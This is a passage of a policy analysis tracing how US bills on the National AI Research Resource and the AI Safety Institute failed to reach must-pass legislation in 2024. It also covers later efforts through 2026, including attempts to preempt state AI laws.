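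On 29 April 2026, the four original Senate sponsors introduced a shorter version of the bill as S. 4441, the *CREATE AI Act* (2026). Young replaced Heinrich as lead sponsor, which made sense in a Republican Senate. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired. SeedAI, a nonprofit, and BSA, a software trade group, supported the bill in statements published by the Office of Senator Todd Young (2026).

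The House Science Committee did not mark up H.R. 2385 for 15 months. On 25 June 2026 it approved the bill by 29 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025). By then the bill had 26 Democratic and 9 Republican sponsors. The staff's replacement text for the markup, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), was more cautious than any earlier version.

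| | Senate committee text, 2024 | S. 4441, April 2026 | House substitute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When NSF must set up NAIRR | Within one year | Within one year | Only if NSF's director finds the pilot successful; no deadline |
| Who operates it | An outside organization chosen by competition | An NSF office, which may delegate tasks | NSF, which may pay an outside organization to run it |
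| Review for ethics, privacy and civil rights | Of the resources and the research done with them | None required | Of the resources |

None of the three texts specifies a funding amount. Both 2026 versions also describe the main task more modestly, as connecting researchers to resources that federal agencies, states and private organizations provide. This is cheaper than buying computing power for them, and it makes NAIRR easier to defend against the charge that the government is trying to build its own AI industry. But the supply would depend on what the providers chose to offer, and a company could stop contributing when it needed the chips itself.

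The House Science Committee unanimously approved the bill in a package with the AI Security and Innovation Act, its new bill for a testing center at NIST. The testing center bill, which also passed unanimously, explicitly bans the center from making or enforcing rules. A testing body without regulatory power no longer faced more opposition than a research subsidy, at least in this committee.

The House substitute still left it to NSF's director to decide whether the pilot had succeeded. The two years originally planned for the pilot had ended that January.

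## The defense bill and the spending bill: what was left out and why

By mid-September 2024, committees in both chambers had approved versions of the institute bill and the CREATE AI Act, and the sponsors needed to attach them to a larger bill. On 24 September, Schumer told reporters that he expected "a nice robust AI package at the end of the year", according to FGS Global (2024), a consultancy.

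The Senate's package of 93 amendments to the defense bill had come out the week before. Schumer's own amendment would have set up the center for AI-enabled weapons. Another would have made it easier for AI companies and independent researchers to warn the government about risks, such as a foreign actor developing malicious software. The package did not include the institute or the research resource. Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024) reported that senators did not plan to bring their defense bill to the floor. They would instead use the amendments in negotiations with the House, so inclusion in the package showed some support but did not guarantee passage.

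### The talks between party leaders

On 18 October, Politico's *Congressional leaders negotiating potential lame-duck deal to address AI concerns* reported that leaders of both parties were privately working on an AI bill. It cited two unnamed people close to the talks, one of whom said that Schumer had started them. Four days later, Bloomberg Law's *Year-end AI bill gains steam, but Congress has challenges ahead* (2024) reported that he had approached Johnson, Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries.

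The leaders had not settled what the package would contain. Bills on AI research and on AI in the workplace looked easiest to agree on, while those on misinformation, elections and national security were more likely to divide the parties. Politico also warned that new spending would be hard to sell while Congress was still arguing over basic budgets, and that members who expected their party to gain power might prefer to wait. Steidler, in *Lame Duck AI Legislation Gets Some Life*, thought a deal would be a "dramatic, swift, and unexpected development".

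A source familiar with the talks told Axios (2024) that they were still going well on election day. Axios expected Congress to focus on research and development bills, including the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act. It thought that if the talks failed, Schumer might put his own package to a vote to blame House Republicans for inaction, but he never held that vote.

Accounts from after the election disagree about the prospects for legislation. An industry source predicted "a very unproductive lame-duck" to Axios (2024) on 12 November. But NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* found members of both parties optimistic about the institute bill, with Republicans the most optimistic. They saw the defense bill as one way to pass it.

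### Campaigns for several bills at once

Advocacy groups tried to help by telling Congress which bills to choose. After the election, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had helped organize the July coalition letter, published a list of twelve. To qualify, according to MacKenzie's *The Lame Duck Dozen*, a bill needed committee approval, sponsors in both parties, and a projected cost of under $50 million. "These should be layups," said Doug Calidas, the group's head of government affairs. The two institute bills came first on the list, which also included the Defiance Act and bills on AI education, standards for synthetic DNA, and energy permits.

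The CREATE AI Act met the first two conditions but was not on the list, probably because a national computing service could easily exceed the $50 million cost limit.

Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for safer AI, made six requests: the CREATE AI Act, the institute bill, the Defiance Act, a nonprofit foundation to support NIST, standards for screening synthetic DNA orders, and a provision in the defense bill to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions. It congratulated Trump and argued that passing the bills would help his administration "hit the ground running on AI governance".

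Some conservative commentators opposed Schumer's effort, but The American Spectator's *Chuck Schumer Is Dead Wrong on AI* (2024) mostly defended software that recommends rents and hotel prices, and did not discuss the institute or the research resource. Lobbying disclosures reveal little about opposition, because organizations must name the bills they lobby on but not their position. Cruz remained the best-documented opponent.

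### The defense text of 7 December

The leaders of the Armed Services committees released the agreed defense bill on 7 December. Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2024) lists 14 provisions on AI and related technology. They include pilot programs for using AI in shipyards and in biotechnology, a program to build advanced computing infrastructure for the Pentagon, and a working group on AI with American allies.

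One provision of the defense bill came fairly close to the AI Safety Institute's work. It directed a Pentagon council to identify AI models that could threaten national security if an adversary obtained them, and to plan how to prevent this. The bill also established an AI Security Center at the National Security Agency. That center would write guidance on protecting AI systems from attack and on using AI securely in national security systems, but would not have the job of testing commercial models for dangerous abilities. The Center for AI Policy welcomed both provisions in *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, and wanted the next defense bill to deal with AI that malfunctions as well as AI in enemy hands.

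All 14 provisions on Akin's list had already been in one chamber's version, ten in the Senate's and four in the House's. The security center had been in the Senate's September package. Encode got its nuclear provision because the House had already passed a statement that AI should not compromise human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The institute and the research resource had not been in either chamber's version.

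Axios reported that negotiators had left out the research resource and a bill to renew the National Quantum Initiative Act, and that the package Schumer and Johnson had been working on "didn't materialize". The bill did support other civilian technology. It authorized more than $3 billion to replace Chinese equipment in American telecommunications networks and up to $500 million for regional technology hubs, a program Schumer had created with Young and Cantwell. It also required a plan for monitoring American investment in Chinese technology, but did not restrict that investment.

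The Senate passed the defense bill on 18 December. Its AI provisions were the first that the 118th Congress had passed and probably the last, according to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions*. They governed how defense agencies use and manage AI, and set no general rules for anyone else.

### The spending bill of 17 December

By then the sponsors' last chance was the bill to keep the government open. Congressional leaders released it on the evening of 17 December, three days before the money ran out. It would have funded the government until 14 March and contained many unrelated measures, including, according to Axios, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, limits on American investment in Chinese technology, and a task force on the next generation of mobile networks. It left out the AI bills that their sponsors had fought for. NIST and the National Science Foundation, which would have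 run the institute and the research resource, also had to wait until 2025 to learn whether they would get more money.

Schumer presented both year-end bills as successes the next morning. According to the Congressional Record (2024), he named AI policy as one of three things he had pushed hard to include in the spending bill, and pointed to the limits on investment in Chinese AI and chips. He also said the defense bill's support for military AI had come up early in his forums. These were real results, but they included neither of the bills his working group had recommended passing.

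Johnson abandoned the spending bill that day without a House vote. Elon Musk had attacked its length and cost in a long series of posts on X, and Trump had come out against it and demanded that Congress also deal with the federal debt limit. On the morning of 19 December, Schumer told the Senate that House Republicans were "in shambles" and a shutdown was less than 48 hours away (Congressional Record (2024)). The House rejected a shorter version that evening and passed another on 20 December, which the Senate passed that night.

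The final law kept the stopgap funding, disaster relief and farm aid but omitted the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the investment limits. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz championed, became law in the spring of 2025, according to Biometric Update. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 later restricted American investment in advanced technology from China and other adversaries, MeriTalk reported. ETO, a technology research project at Georgetown University, says Congress did this by amending the Defense Production Act.

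Even if the sponsors had got the AI bills into the spending bill text of 17 December, they would almost certainly have lost them by the 20th, since Cruz could not save his own bill. The defense bill had been the only realistic option, and that option had closed on 7 December.

### The evidence on who stopped the bills

Schumer gave his explanation in a Senate speech on 10 December (Congressional Record, 2024). He said that he and Johnson had agreed that "all our committees should keep working together" to find a way to pass AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans "chose to walk away from the bipartisan negotiations" after the elections.

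Schumer's description was weaker than Axios's later summary, which said the two men had agreed to get AI legislation done. Johnson could have agreed that committees should keep working without accepting any particular bill, and he had said publicly that he was wary of "red tape". Nothing on the record shows that he ever accepted the institute.

Schumer also had reasons to put all the blame on the Senate, since he was explaining a failure of his own project and still hoped to make a deal with Johnson in 2025. He named no opponents. He first blamed "Senate Republicans", but later in the speech he spoke of a "handful". The second description is more convincing, because he thanked Young and Rounds for their work, and NOTUS had found other Republicans hopeful about the institute bill.

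Later that week, Axios reported that lawmakers had been unable to put several AI measures into must-pass legislation because of "a few Senate Republican hold-outs, including Cruz". It did not name the others or cite a source. It gave the institute bill as an example, and reported that Cruz saw such bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation.

Cruz gave his reason for opposing the institute at the July markup, where he said that the bill took the powers Biden gave NIST and "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute" (MeriTalk). He did not describe his part in the negotiations in his public statements during the lame-duck session. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), which publicized his letter to Garland, mentions neither the year-end talks nor the two bills. His opposition to the institute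 is therefore certain, but the claim that he kept it out of the final legislation rests on Axios's reporting.

That claim is quite believable. As one of the four corners, Cruz had a near-veto over adding the institute to the defense bill, and he had already tried to delete it in committee. When the spending bill appeared, it contained his AI bill but not Cantwell's.

The evidence that Cruz's opposition kept out the CREATE AI Act is weaker, because Axios did not say that he objected to it. The bill may have suffered from a more general problem in the Senate Commerce Committee. The quantum bill was also stuck there. An industry source said that it had the votes to pass the House, but that industry had not seen any Senate text to reconcile with the House's. The committee had also postponed its AI markup several times, so delay may have done as much harm as opposition.

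Cruz had already fought the institute in July, when nobody knew who would control the Senate, so the election doesn't explain his opposition. The election made him much harder to overrule, and Republicans who wanted the bill could now wait, which explains why the talks failed when they did. Young seems to have accepted this. He told Axios that he would reintroduce the bill and was "happy to call it something else".

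A general reluctance to spend is a less persuasive explanation. The House's institute bill specified only $10 million, while the defense bill authorized more than $3.5 billion for two civilian technology programs. The comparison is not exact, because Republicans could defend the larger program as protection against Chinese spying. Still, cost is more likely to have hurt the CREATE AI Act than the institute.

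The bills' weak connection to defense does not fully explain why negotiators left them out, since the technology hubs were included and were no more military than the research resource. Negotiators were wary of extra measures in general. Punchbowl News reported in November that House Republicans' plans to add several China bills were also in trouble. But negotiators could make exceptions when enough of the responsible leaders agreed. The institute lacked that agreement, most likely because of Cruz and a few colleagues, and after the election the other Republicans had little reason to press them.

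### The attempts to limit state AI laws

In 2025 Cruz, by then chairman, was the one who needed a larger bill to carry his measure, which would stop states from regulating AI. He first tried the Republicans' tax and spending bill. The Texas Tribune (2025) described a version that used $500 million in AI infrastructure money as leverage over the states. Outside groups campaigned against the measure, and Democrats found allies among conservative Republicans. Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company* names Josh Hawley, Ron Johnson and Blackburn as the Republican senators who joined forces to block it.

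Cruz negotiated a compromise with Blackburn, but Cantwell objected that it "does nothing to protect kids or consumers", as IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reported. The deal then fell through, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure (Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025)). Opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, because Cruz voted with the majority and his allies had nothing to gain by holding out once he had lost the deal.

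Late that year, Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, circulated new language to override state laws, The Daily Signal reported, citing Axios. This time they were likely to attach it to the defense bill. Technology companies and the White House's AI chief supported the idea, but on 2 December Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025)). According to the Washington Examiner, lawmakers did not want to stop states from acting before there was a national framework.

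The ban would have interfered with existing state laws and faced an organized campaign against it, while the institute bill was voluntary and had broad industry support. Even so, the 2025 outcome makes it harder to blame the 2024 failure on divided government alone. Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House in 2025, but their leaders still could not attach a contested AI measure to a must-pass bill when some of their own members objected.

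The defense bill remained the main way to pass AI legislation. Kraus (2026) observed in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT had gone through it. The fiscal year 2027 bill had passed the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October 2026, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The AI sections in an early House Armed Services Committee draft were about the Pentagon's own systems and included a program for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models quickly.

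The annual defense bill was still attracting unrelated proposals in 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) supported adding provisions on the Export-Import Bank and organized retail theft. Tiahrt's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) urged negotiators in November to leave out limits on exports of AI chips.

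In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a separate bill that would write existing federal AI programs into law and override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The bill offered something to both supporters of the federal programs and opponents of state regulation.
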